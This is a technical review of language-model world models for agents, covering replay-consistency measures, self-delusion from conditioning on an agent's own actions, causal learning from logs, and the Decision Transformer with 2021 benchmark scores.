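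However, the consistency ratio can hide disagreements because it compares totals. If a world model made an agent fail ten tasks that it can solve in the real environment and succeed at ten others that it can't, the ratio would still be 1. The ratio can even exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 in SciWorld (1.07). In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the agent also solved when they replayed its actions from the world model. They call this the pairwise consistency ratio.

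They used the same fine-tuned WebShop model and 200 tasks. The agent Qwen3-8B solved 29 tasks in the real shop and 24 on replay, for an ordinary ratio of 0.83. It solved only 10 tasks in both, for a pairwise ratio of 0.345. GPT-5 solved 78 tasks in the real shop, 71 on replay and 57 in both, for an ordinary ratio of 0.91 and a pairwise ratio of 0.73. For Qwen3-8B in particular, the model was much better at predicting how many tasks the agent would solve than which ones.

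The ordinary ratio also depends heavily on the details of the test. For GPT-5 in WebShop, Li and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.61, while Huang and colleagues reported 0.91 with the same world model. GPT-5's success rate in the real shop was 51% in the first study and 39% in the second.

### Unfamiliar agents and unfamiliar rooms

Li and colleagues collected their data with GPT-4o, so their world models were trained on few examples of actions that GPT-4o rarely takes. Weaker agents often behave differently, repeating failed commands, wandering off or trying things that make no sense. GPT-4o-mini had a consistency ratio of only 0.16 in WebShop.

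To test whether more varied data would help, Li and colleagues trained two SciWorld models on 4,000 trajectories each. The first model's data came entirely from GPT-4o, while the second's contained 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 with the first model to 0.81 with the second, even though it was not one of the four agents. This matches the theory's prediction and suggests that behavioural coverage, the range of actions and situations in the training data, matters as well as the amount of data.

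The evidence is weaker than the two ratios make it look. GPT-4o-mini solves only 12.6% of SciWorld tasks in the real environment, and its success on replay rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, or about eight more tasks in 200. Averaged over the four agents that contributed no data to either model, success on replay rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%, because gains for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were roughly offset by a loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did contribute to the mixed data, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Mixing agents seems to help the weakest one, but this experiment doesn't establish a general improvement.

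Huang and colleagues found a more severe problem with weak agents. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, solved none of 200 real TextWorld games but appeared to solve 85 in the fine-tuned world model. The world model had learned mostly from competent play, in which sensible-looking sequences of commands usually end in success, and it may have continued the small agent's muddled games in the same way. GPT-5 solved all 200 games in both settings. A developer who used this world model to evaluate agents would therefore overrate the weak ones.

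Unfamiliar rooms caused much less trouble than unfamiliar agents. Li and colleagues tested their ALFWorld model on familiar kinds of room with new layouts, and on tasks with room types or layouts that were absent from training. The Qwen world model's average consistency ratios were 0.94 and 0.96, about the same as for ordinary test games, so it had clearly not just memorized particular kitchens. But the prompt again listed where everything was, so the model only had to apply household rules to a new list of objects. A test without the list would show whether it could also guess where things are in a new kitchen.

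### Facts that drop out of fluent predictions

*From Word to World* mostly counts errors, whereas *MEMWM* (2026) sorts them by the facts they get wrong, which could help identify the harmful ones. In household games, a predicted observation may put an object in the wrong container. In science games, it may change a temperature or whether a device is on. In the shopping environment, it may garble a product's identifier, price or available options. Predictions with these errors still read well, and nearly all of their words are right.

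Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a predicted observation is correct. MemWM tested it by deliberately corrupting real observations. When product identifiers on a shop page were swapped, the word-overlap score (which runs from 0 to 1) was still 0.989. When objects in ALFWorld were moved to the wrong place, it was 0.92. Exact matching is too strict and gave harmless paraphrases a score of 0. MemWM's alternative, structured state fidelity, extracts facts from the predicted and real observations and compares them. For example, "the apple is in the fridge" becomes a relation between two objects. This measure gave paraphrases a full score, the misplaced objects 0 and the swapped product identifiers 0.45. Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter in each environment, so the measure doesn't transfer automatically to a new one.

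Huang and colleagues showed the same weakness in word overlap by removing from a page either the product that the agent was about to click on or some products that it didn't need. Word overlap was 0.96 without the needed product and 0.80 without the others, so the page that made the agent's next action impossible scored higher. Word overlap and usefulness to the agent also conflicted for the two models in the earlier shopping example.

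The two groups tried different remedies. Huang and colleagues trained the world model further, with a reward for preserving behaviour. A separate language model estimates how likely the next recorded action is after the real observation and after the predicted one, and the reward is higher when the two estimates are closer. This training cut the tiny agent's false successes in TextWorld from 85 to 19. In WebShop, the pairwise ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for Qwen3-8B but only from 0.73 to 0.74 for GPT-5.

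MemWM instead adds a memory that the world model can use before each prediction. For ALFWorld, the memory contains short hints based on the model's past mistakes, such as to keep an opened fridge open and not to call it empty unless the agent has seen that it is. For WebShop, it stores pages from earlier visits, including product names and prices. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, fidelity in WebShop was 0.726 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.814 after reinforcement learning and 0.884 after reinforcement learning with memory. The gains from memory were smaller in ALFWorld (0.861 to 0.894) and SciWorld (0.902 to 0.915). WebShop probably benefits most because a stored page supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to make up.

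The paper's headline gain of 206% is misleading. It comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in one environment, ALFWorld, where the model's fidelity rose from 0.286 to 0.876. Reinforcement learning without memory raised it to 0.848, so memory added only 0.028. The starting score also looks like an outlier, since a model with about a seventh as many parameters scored 0.815 after the same kind of fine-tuning.

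Memory did help an agent that used the model to plan. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 49% with the ordinary fine-tuned model and 57% with MemWM. The rate fell to 44% with irrelevant memories in the prompt, so the benefit came from the content of the memories, not merely from a longer prompt.

### Checking a purchase before making it

In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues had the agent simulate a purchase with their world model before making it. If the model predicted success, the agent bought the item. Otherwise, it kept shopping. The researchers varied how many of these checks the agent could make in one task.

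| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents did better with checks than without them, but more checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points with up to two checks and only 7.9 with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the conversation the agent is responding to, so the agent behaves less and less like those in the training data. The strongest agents gained little. A difference of two points is about four tasks in 200, which could easily be chance.

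The check works with a fairly inaccurate model because the model only has to predict whether the purchase will succeed, not the text of the next page. It also has to make this prediction only once, at the step where a mistake can't be undone.

Huang and colleagues used the WebShop model more heavily. At every step, the agent proposed five actions, the model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose among them. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.0%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 14.5% to 24.0%. Their behaviour-trained version added only another 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. A world model can therefore improve an agent's choices even when its pairwise ratio for that agent is 0.345. This may be because errors have less time to build up when the model predicts one step than when it simulates a whole task.

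World models can also produce training data. Li and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 successful trajectories from either the real environment or the world model, and the two sets worked about equally well in SciWorld and WebShop. They used the world model to label which of its own trajectories had succeeded, so some of the successes were presumably false. In another experiment, agents had higher success rates in ALFWorld and SciWorld when they learned to predict observations from 1,000 trajectories before learning to act.

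### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) gives a common interpretation of these results, which is that prompted models are unreliable simulators and that fine-tuning closes most of the gap in structured environments but less of it in open-ended ones such as WebShop. This is accurate, but fine-tuning is not the only difference between the prompted and fine-tuned models. Developers had already trained GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as assistants, and these models are probably much larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Their scores reflect the combined effects of pretraining, assistant training and the prompt.

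Simple prompting still works poorly with much newer models. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, to act as the environment. In ALFWorld, an agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but only 3% of its action sequences worked when replayed in the real game. The agent completed 93% when it played the real game directly. In SciWorld, success fell from 92.5% in the simulation to 45% on replay, compared with 85% when the agent acted directly in the real environment.

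One of their examples shows how this can happen. The agent tries to "put" a tissue box somewhere. The command has no effect in the real game, which only accepts "move", but the prompted model predicts that the agent has put the box down. Its later predictions are consistent with that mistake, and the simulated task ends in success. Since ALFWorld tasks typically involve putting an object somewhere, one wrong rule of this kind could make a large share of the simulations wrong. Multiplying average accuracies would also fail to reveal this problem, because a model that predicts almost every step correctly can still be wrong about the one command that most tasks need.

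GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it had notes about the game. Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, uses a language model to turn recorded trajectories into a reference book of commands, rules and examples. During play, the world model uses this book and keeps an explicit record of what has changed. With 40 recorded successes and no change to the model's parameters, the consistency ratio in ALFWorld rose from 0.03 to 0.91. In SciWorld, it rose from 0.53 to 0.71. In separate tests of single predictions in seven other environments, the average score from an AI judge was 69.5 out of 100 with a plain prompt, 70.8 with the record-keeping alone, 74.4 with the reference book in the prompt and 75.9 with the full system. The plain prompt therefore mainly lacked information about the particular environment, which the model could use when it was provided.

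A model can also learn this information through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off at about 20,000 training trajectories, and that a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 7 billion. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories in WebShop and up to the full 160,000 examples in StableToolBench, and larger models helped more in these two environments. With only 1,000 trajectories per environment, training on several environments together usually worked better than training on each separately, so some of what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends this kind of model to seven domains, including web browsers and Android phones.

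None of these experiments measures what pretraining contributes. Zhu distinguishes between the implicit knowledge of the world that a model may pick up from general text and explicit training on interactions, and the fine-tuned models have had both. Qwen and Llama had different pretraining, but after the same fine-tuning their exact-match scores were within two points of each other in every environment. Training on the trajectories may account for most of their accuracy, or both models may have learned equally useful things beforehand. Separating these explanations would require training a randomly initialized network on the same trajectories. Testing the base models with a few examples and no fine-tuning would also help, since the assistant-trained versions may have gained or lost predictive ability during that training.

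## Does the model treat its own actions as evidence?

A network trained on a log can make wrong predictions even about actions that are common in the log. Suppose half of the players in the lamp game secretly look up what is in the drawer and open it only if it holds the lamp. The other half always open it. If the drawer holds the lamp in 50 out of 100 games, all 50 players in those games open it. In the other 50 games, only the 25 players who didn't look it up open the drawer. The lamp therefore appears after 50 of the 75 openings in the log, and a network with the lowest possible loss gives it a probability of two thirds after an opening, even though the drawer holds the lamp in only half of the games.

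That forecast is right for a player from this log, whose choice is a clue about the drawer, but wrong for someone who opens the drawer without looking anything up, because their chance is still one half. A planner that used the network would compute $-1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 9 = 5$ points for opening the drawer, instead of the true 3.5.

Using an action as a clue in this way is called conditioning on it. An intervention, written do(a), sets the action from outside, so the action is not evidence about what is in the drawer. The lamp's presence is a confounder because it affects both the action and the result. A language model that generates its own actions hasn't looked in the drawer, but it learned its predictions from players who may have.

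### A prize and a frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the resulting errors self-delusions, or auto-suggestive delusions. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let $z$ be the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An expert knows $z$ and always opens that box. The log records the box the expert opened, $a$, and its contents, but not what the expert knew. It therefore has only two kinds of entry, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", which are equally common.

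A model of this log predicts the expert perfectly well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. If the model now has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random according to the same probabilities. Say it picks box 1. Conditioning on that choice gives

$$p(z{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{p(a{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,p(z{=}1)}{\sum_z p(a{=}1 \mid z)\,p(z)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

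so the model predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have done the same for box 2. But the model made its choice without knowing $z$, so the chance of picking box 1 was one half wherever the prize was. Putting that into the same formula gives the correct posterior:

$$p(z{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

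The probability of a prize averages over the two possibilities:

$$p(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = \sum_z p(\text{prize} \mid z, a{=}1)\,p(z) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If a prize adds 1 point and a frog subtracts 1, opening a box is worth 0 points on average, but the model predicts 1. A planner that used this prediction would open the box rather than take half a point for walking away.

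The model makes no mistakes on its training data, so a larger network or a longer log wouldn't help. The problem isn't caused by rare actions either, since the expert opens each box half the time. If the expert picked the wrong box in 10% of games, the log would contain every combination of choice and result, but the model would still predict a prize with probability 0.9 instead of the correct 0.5.

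The result of an action is still good evidence. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the prize is in box 2, no matter who opened box 1 or why.

### What the log leaves open

Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in that box. The log would look exactly the same, however much data we collected, but choosing box 1 would now guarantee that the prize is there, so $p(z{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1))$ would be 1.

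Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the delusion because its models don't assign probabilities to the agent's actions. As Ortega and colleagues explain, the action is an external input that selects one distribution from a family, as in $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The model has no factor $p(a \mid z)$, so the choice of action can't count as evidence about $z$. An agent that opens boxes itself also collects suitable data, since half of its choices reveal a frog. But treating the action as an input doesn't correct for misleading data in a log. An offline learner that estimated the chance of a prize in box 1 by counting the expert's results would still get 1.

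Conditioning and intervening agree when the text contains everything the actor knew that also bears on the result. If each entry in the log began with "The prize is in box 1" or "The prize is in box 2", the expert's choice would add no information about where the prize is. The original lamp game also meets this condition, because the log includes the screen, which is all its players see. The trajectories that Li and colleagues collected roughly meet it too, because GPT-4o chose its actions from the game's text. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference can be negligible when the observations strongly imply the hidden fact, even if they don't state it.

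Much human writing doesn't meet the condition, because people write about things they have seen, looked up or remembered, and often don't say how they know. For example, a doctor's note may name the drug without describing how ill the patient looked.

### Five slot machines

A delusion can reinforce itself over several steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that each pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitating this expert is given all of these probabilities, but not which machine is best.

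Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The table shows the probability it should then assign to machine 3 being the best, for each way of treating its own choice.

| | Own choice counts as evidence | Own choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After machine 3 pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Under conditioning, the model is more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start, even though the machine has just failed to pay. It is then likely to play machine 3 again and to treat that play as further evidence for it. In one simulated run, the conditioning model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, whereas the intervening model mostly played the best machine by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the table shows why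 they turned out this way.

The intervening model follows the same rule as Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems of this kind. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, then acts as an expert would if that hypothesis were true.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ordinary training on a log produces the conditional probabilities. To train a network that gives the interventional ones, Ortega and colleagues propose keeping an expert who knows the hidden fact on hand during training. Each step then goes as follows:

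1. The network predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out.
2. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the network gave to that action. This is counterfactual teaching, since the expert's action never takes place.
3. The environment responds to the network's action, and the loss depends on how well the network predicted the response. This is factual teaching.

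The recorded history contains the network's own choices, which carry no hidden information, so the network can't lower its loss by using them as evidence. In the two-box example, half of its choices lead to a frog, so it learns to predict a prize with probability one half.

An older method, DAgger, also asks an expert what they would do in situations the learner has reached. It does this to train the learner on situations the expert would avoid, so the expert's answers matter less as the imitation improves. But when there is a hidden confounder, even a learner that imitates the log perfectly needs those answers.

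This training doesn't work with a fixed log. If the network picks box 2 where the expert picked box 1, the log doesn't record what would have happened next. Switching to another entry that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize is in a different place there. Ortega and colleagues described learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

### The padlock

Letting the network act and then training it on the results also works, and it doesn't require an expert who can say what they would have done. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that this removes the delusion in the simple case of one hidden fact and one action. In the new data, the action is independent of the hidden fact, so the frequency of each result equals its probability under an intervention. (The paper also describes a related error that concerns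 the agent's future choices.)

One test of this uses a padlock with 15 two-way switches. The switches start in random positions, a player flips one at a time, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, but the last five are random in each game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never flip a switch that is already right. A small transformer trained on this data can learn the first ten digits but has no way to find out the last five.

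But the network can learn that experts always succeed. When it flips some of the last five switches itself, it predicts that the lock will open, as if an expert had chosen them. The researchers measured this delusion as the divergence between the network's predicted chance of success and the correct one. A network that predicts success with probability 1 when the true chance is one in four would score 1.386.

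| Training | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opens |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert play, then the network's own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Training on its own attempts made the network's forecasts much more accurate, but the network opened the lock hardly any more often. A player who sets the first ten switches correctly and then flips each of the last five once tries 6 of the 32 possible settings of those five, and therefore succeeds 18.75% of the time. Both networks did slightly worse than that, so the more accurate forecasts didn't improve the search.

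The expert data was still essential, because it taught the network the first ten digits. Fifteen random flips pass through at most 16 of the 32,768 possible codes, so their chance of success is about 0.05%. The network trained only on random play did no better.

The remedy depends on how the environment responds. If a language model's invented claims go straight into the next training set, nothing corrects them, and Ortega and colleagues warn that this only confirms the model's errors.

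### Building on invented facts

Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to text. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts the correction that there are tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. Suppose the model gave that name a probability of 10%, but people who name an author in writing are right 95% of the time. Once "Maxwell" is in the text, a model that conditions on it will continue as if the name were 95% likely to be right, even though the model has received no new evidence.

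This would explain why a model builds on a false statement, but not why it makes the statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

Language models do build on their mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore often recognize the false claims they had used to defend an answer. This fits the delusion theory, but there are other possible explanations.

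*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how often models recover from the same error in the user's message and in their own answer. In 14 models that don't reason before answering, the "blind spot", or the relative drop in recovery when the error is in the model's own answer, averaged 64.5%. With a drop that size, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of them in its own answer. Tsui attributes this to training examples in which assistants almost never correct themselves. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

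The delusion theory can accommodate this result, because if the assistant's statements in the training examples are nearly always right, a statement's appearance in the assistant's turn is good evidence that it is true. But the theory only requires a model to treat its own text and other text as evidence, not to give its own more weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) likewise found that models tended to stick to their first answer, and that this bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Something about the model's own role seems to matter in both experiments.

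Two other mechanisms can produce similar behaviour without any false inference about the world:

- **A careless author.** Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total. The more errors the researchers inserted into a model's earlier answers, the more errors it made later. The prompt contained every fact the model needed, so there was no hidden fact about the world to be wrong about. The model may instead have inferred that the author of the earlier answers was careless and continued in the same way. Larger models were affected too, but models that reason before answering were not.
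- **Copying.** Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on tool calls that had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen the error message. Replacing the error message with a neutral reply showed that 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call in the text. A chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers might therefore just be repeating a phrase.

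None of these experiments varied what the original writers knew, which is what the delusion theory is about. To test the theory directly, researchers could train two language models on texts that differ only in whether their writers knew a certain fact, then compare how each model continues after guessing that fact. Douglas and colleagues named full-scale language models as a next step for their own work.

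A model could avoid the problem if it recognized its own text and discounted it as evidence. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that a base model's predictions were about equally uncertain after its own text and after text from other models. Models with assistant training were noticeably more certain after their own text. In one family of models, this difference first appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning widened it. So models with assistant training do, in some sense, distinguish their own text from other text. But a model can be more certain about what comes next without discounting its earlier guesses, and the experiments didn't test whether these models discount theirs.

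### Learning to experiment from a log

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that a learner can passively receive data that contains interventions. For example, someone who reads a paper about an experiment still learns the result of an intervention. A network trained on such data can learn a strategy of experimenting first and then using the results.

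Researchers tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then set whichever variable would raise a given target most. They trained a network purely to imitate the expert's actions, on episodes in which D never affected E. In the test, D was a main influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than rules based on correlations or on repeating the most successful experiment.

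The researchers also gave a language version of a similar task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture made an object valuable. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of these features mattered, while in the test the third one did. Chinchilla succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

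These results are consistent with the prize-or-frog argument. The expert with five variables starts out not knowing the links and learns them from experiments that the log records in full, so the log contains everything the expert knew. If the people in the prize-or-frog log had looked into a box before choosing, and the log had recorded it, a network could have learned to look first too. On the internet, debugging sessions often show how the programmer found the fault, while encyclopedia articles mostly state facts without showing how anyone learned them. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge and that learning from one's own actions can be much more effective.

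### Newer tests of intervention

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer on an artificial language that describes 59,049 small causal systems, each with four numerical variables. The text marks observations with "OBS" and interventions with "DO". For 1,000 of the systems, the network saw only noisy results of interventions and no examples of causal reasoning. It still answered counterfactual questions about them (what a variable would have been if another had been set differently) with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. Changing the network's internal representation of a causal link changed its answers as the mathematics predicts.

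Next-token prediction can therefore teach a network to handle interventions correctly, but the markers supply a distinction that the prize-or-frog log lacks. Ortega and colleagues had recommended treating a symbol and its intervened version as two different symbols, which ordinary text rarely does. *CausalNTP* (2026) studies the related problem of text that doesn't present causes before effects. It finds that reordering the training text isn't enough when the text the network sees in use has a different order, and proposes training the network to make the same predictions from either order.

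Finished agents can use evidence from interventions well when someone tells them what to find out. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gave agents simulated systems to observe or intervene in. On simple questions about a named cause and effect, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% accuracy in at least one version of the test. In a harder task, agents had 15 experiments to repair a failing system with about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse. An answer counted only if the repair worked and the explanation was right. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

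The models struggled more with multiple causes than with confounding. In some systems, confounding made a helpful control look harmful in the passive data. GPT-6 Astra still found a working repair in 56% of these systems, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%. When two independent causes each needed a repair, no model succeeded in more than 6% of cases. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but only about half of their attempts ever included a working repair. In the other attempts, they usually missed a second control or the right dose.

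## How do the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer work?

A network that perfectly imitates the long lamp log averages 0.7 points, because four players in five leave at once. To make the network play like the careful fifth, we write each game's final score at the top of its transcript before training. Players who leave at once score 0. Careful players score 8 if there is a lamp (−1 for opening the drawer, then −1 + 10 for taking the lamp) and −1 if there isn't. Every game marked 8 therefore starts with "open drawer". If we start a new transcript with an 8, a network trained on the marked log opens the drawer. It averages 3.5 points as long as it leaves when the drawer is empty, as every careful player did.

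The Decision Transformer (2021) uses outcome conditioning in video games and simulated robot tasks. It chooses actions based on a desired outcome, without planning or predicting what the actions will do. The Trajectory Transformer, which another group developed at the same time, predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to plan. Both are small transformers trained from scratch on logs of play, not language models.

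### Upside-down reinforcement learning

The idea is slightly older than the Decision Transformer. An ordinary value function takes an action as input and predicts the return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the desired return an input and the action the output.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made this into a working algorithm. Their agent follows commands of the form "earn $d^r$ points in the next $d^h$ steps". With enough recorded play, one could answer a command by counting:

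$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$ points in total, and $N^a$ is the number of those that begin with action $a$.

In their toy example, the first action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point. The second action earns 1 point and ends the game. So the second action is the right response to "earn 1 point in one step", and the first is the right response to "earn 1 point in two steps". Real logs rarely contain an exact match for a command, so a neural network replaces the counting and generalizes from similar cases. After every step, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and one step from the time left.

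Srivastava and colleagues' agent also collected its own data. It stored the best episodes so far, trained on them, and then played new episodes with a desired return up to one standard deviation above the stored episodes' average return.

### The Decision Transformer step by step

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied outcome conditioning to fixed logs, using a transformer that can read many past steps. It represents each step of a trajectory as three items in order: the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. During training, the return-to-go is computed from the rewards in the log. A learned layer turns each return, state and action into a vector, without a vocabulary of words, and the transformer reads the last $K$ steps as $3K$ vectors.

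The loss covers only the actions. When there is a fixed set of actions to choose from, it is the usual cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_{\theta}(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat{R}_t, s_t)$$

For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. To play, the program does the following:

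1. It sets a target return, such as an expert's typical score, and reads the first state from the environment.
2. The network outputs an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target and adds the new target and state to the sequence.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the episode ends.

In the lamp game, the target starts at 8. Opening the drawer loses a point, so the target rises to 9, the number of points for taking the lamp.

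### Shortest routes from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a route-finding task. An agent moves around a network of 20 nodes connected by one-way links and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal node. The return-to-go is therefore minus the number of steps left. The training data consists of 1,000 ten-step random walks and includes no examples of deliberate route-finding.

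For this task, the transformer also predicts the return-to-go, so nobody has to know the length of the shortest route in advance. At each node, it assigns a probability to every possible number of remaining steps $k$, based on the outcomes of the random walks. The program multiplies each probability by $(11-k)^{10}$, which strongly favours short routes, and samples a return from the reweighted distribution. The transformer then outputs an action that fits this return.

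Suppose one walk went from A to the goal through B, C and D, and another went from E through B straight to the goal. From A, the only route in the data goes to B first and takes four steps. At B, half of the walks took three more steps and half took one. The multiplication turns these equal chances into about 10% for three steps and 90% for one, so the agent most likely goes straight to the goal, following a route (A, B, goal) that no walk in the data took.

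The ordinary Decision Transformer does not choose a new target at each node, so it wouldn't find this route if it started with a target of −4. After one step its target would be −3, and at B it would follow the first walker through C and D.

In the experiment, the generated routes were nearly as short as possible. Only 15.8% were new combinations of this kind. The rest matched a segment of some random walk, so most of the improvement came from picking out lucky walks. Even the new combinations don't require the network to predict states, because the environment provides the agent's position after every move.

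### Scores from 2021

The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method of the time. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the log so that it doesn't pick them by mistake.

For Atari games, Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of a log of another agent's play, or 500,000 transitions per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, these were the results:

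| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL in three of the four games and far behind in Qbert. Each of its scores averages only three training runs, and the Breakout runs varied widely.

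The other main test used D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots that run or hop, where 100 is an expert's score. Over nine logs, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9. This lead was probably not real, because Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from its original paper. *RvS* (2021) points out that published CQL scores from the first version of D4RL are not comparable with scores on the corrected version. When Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues ran CQL on the corrected logs for *RvS*, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine tasks.

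The Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. Chen and colleagues moved the whole return in three of the logs to the last step. On one of them, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. CQL has to pass value estimates back one step at a time, whereas a return-to-go already includes the final reward at the first step.

### Copying the best games

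The Decision Transformer might simply be imitating the best part of its training data. To check, Chen and colleagues introduced percentile behaviour cloning, which copies actions from only the top X% of the data, ranked by episode return.

| Data | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot logs (average) | 54.9 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
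| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

(The paper prints 56.1 as the Decision Transformer's average on the robot logs, but its eight scores average 54.9.)

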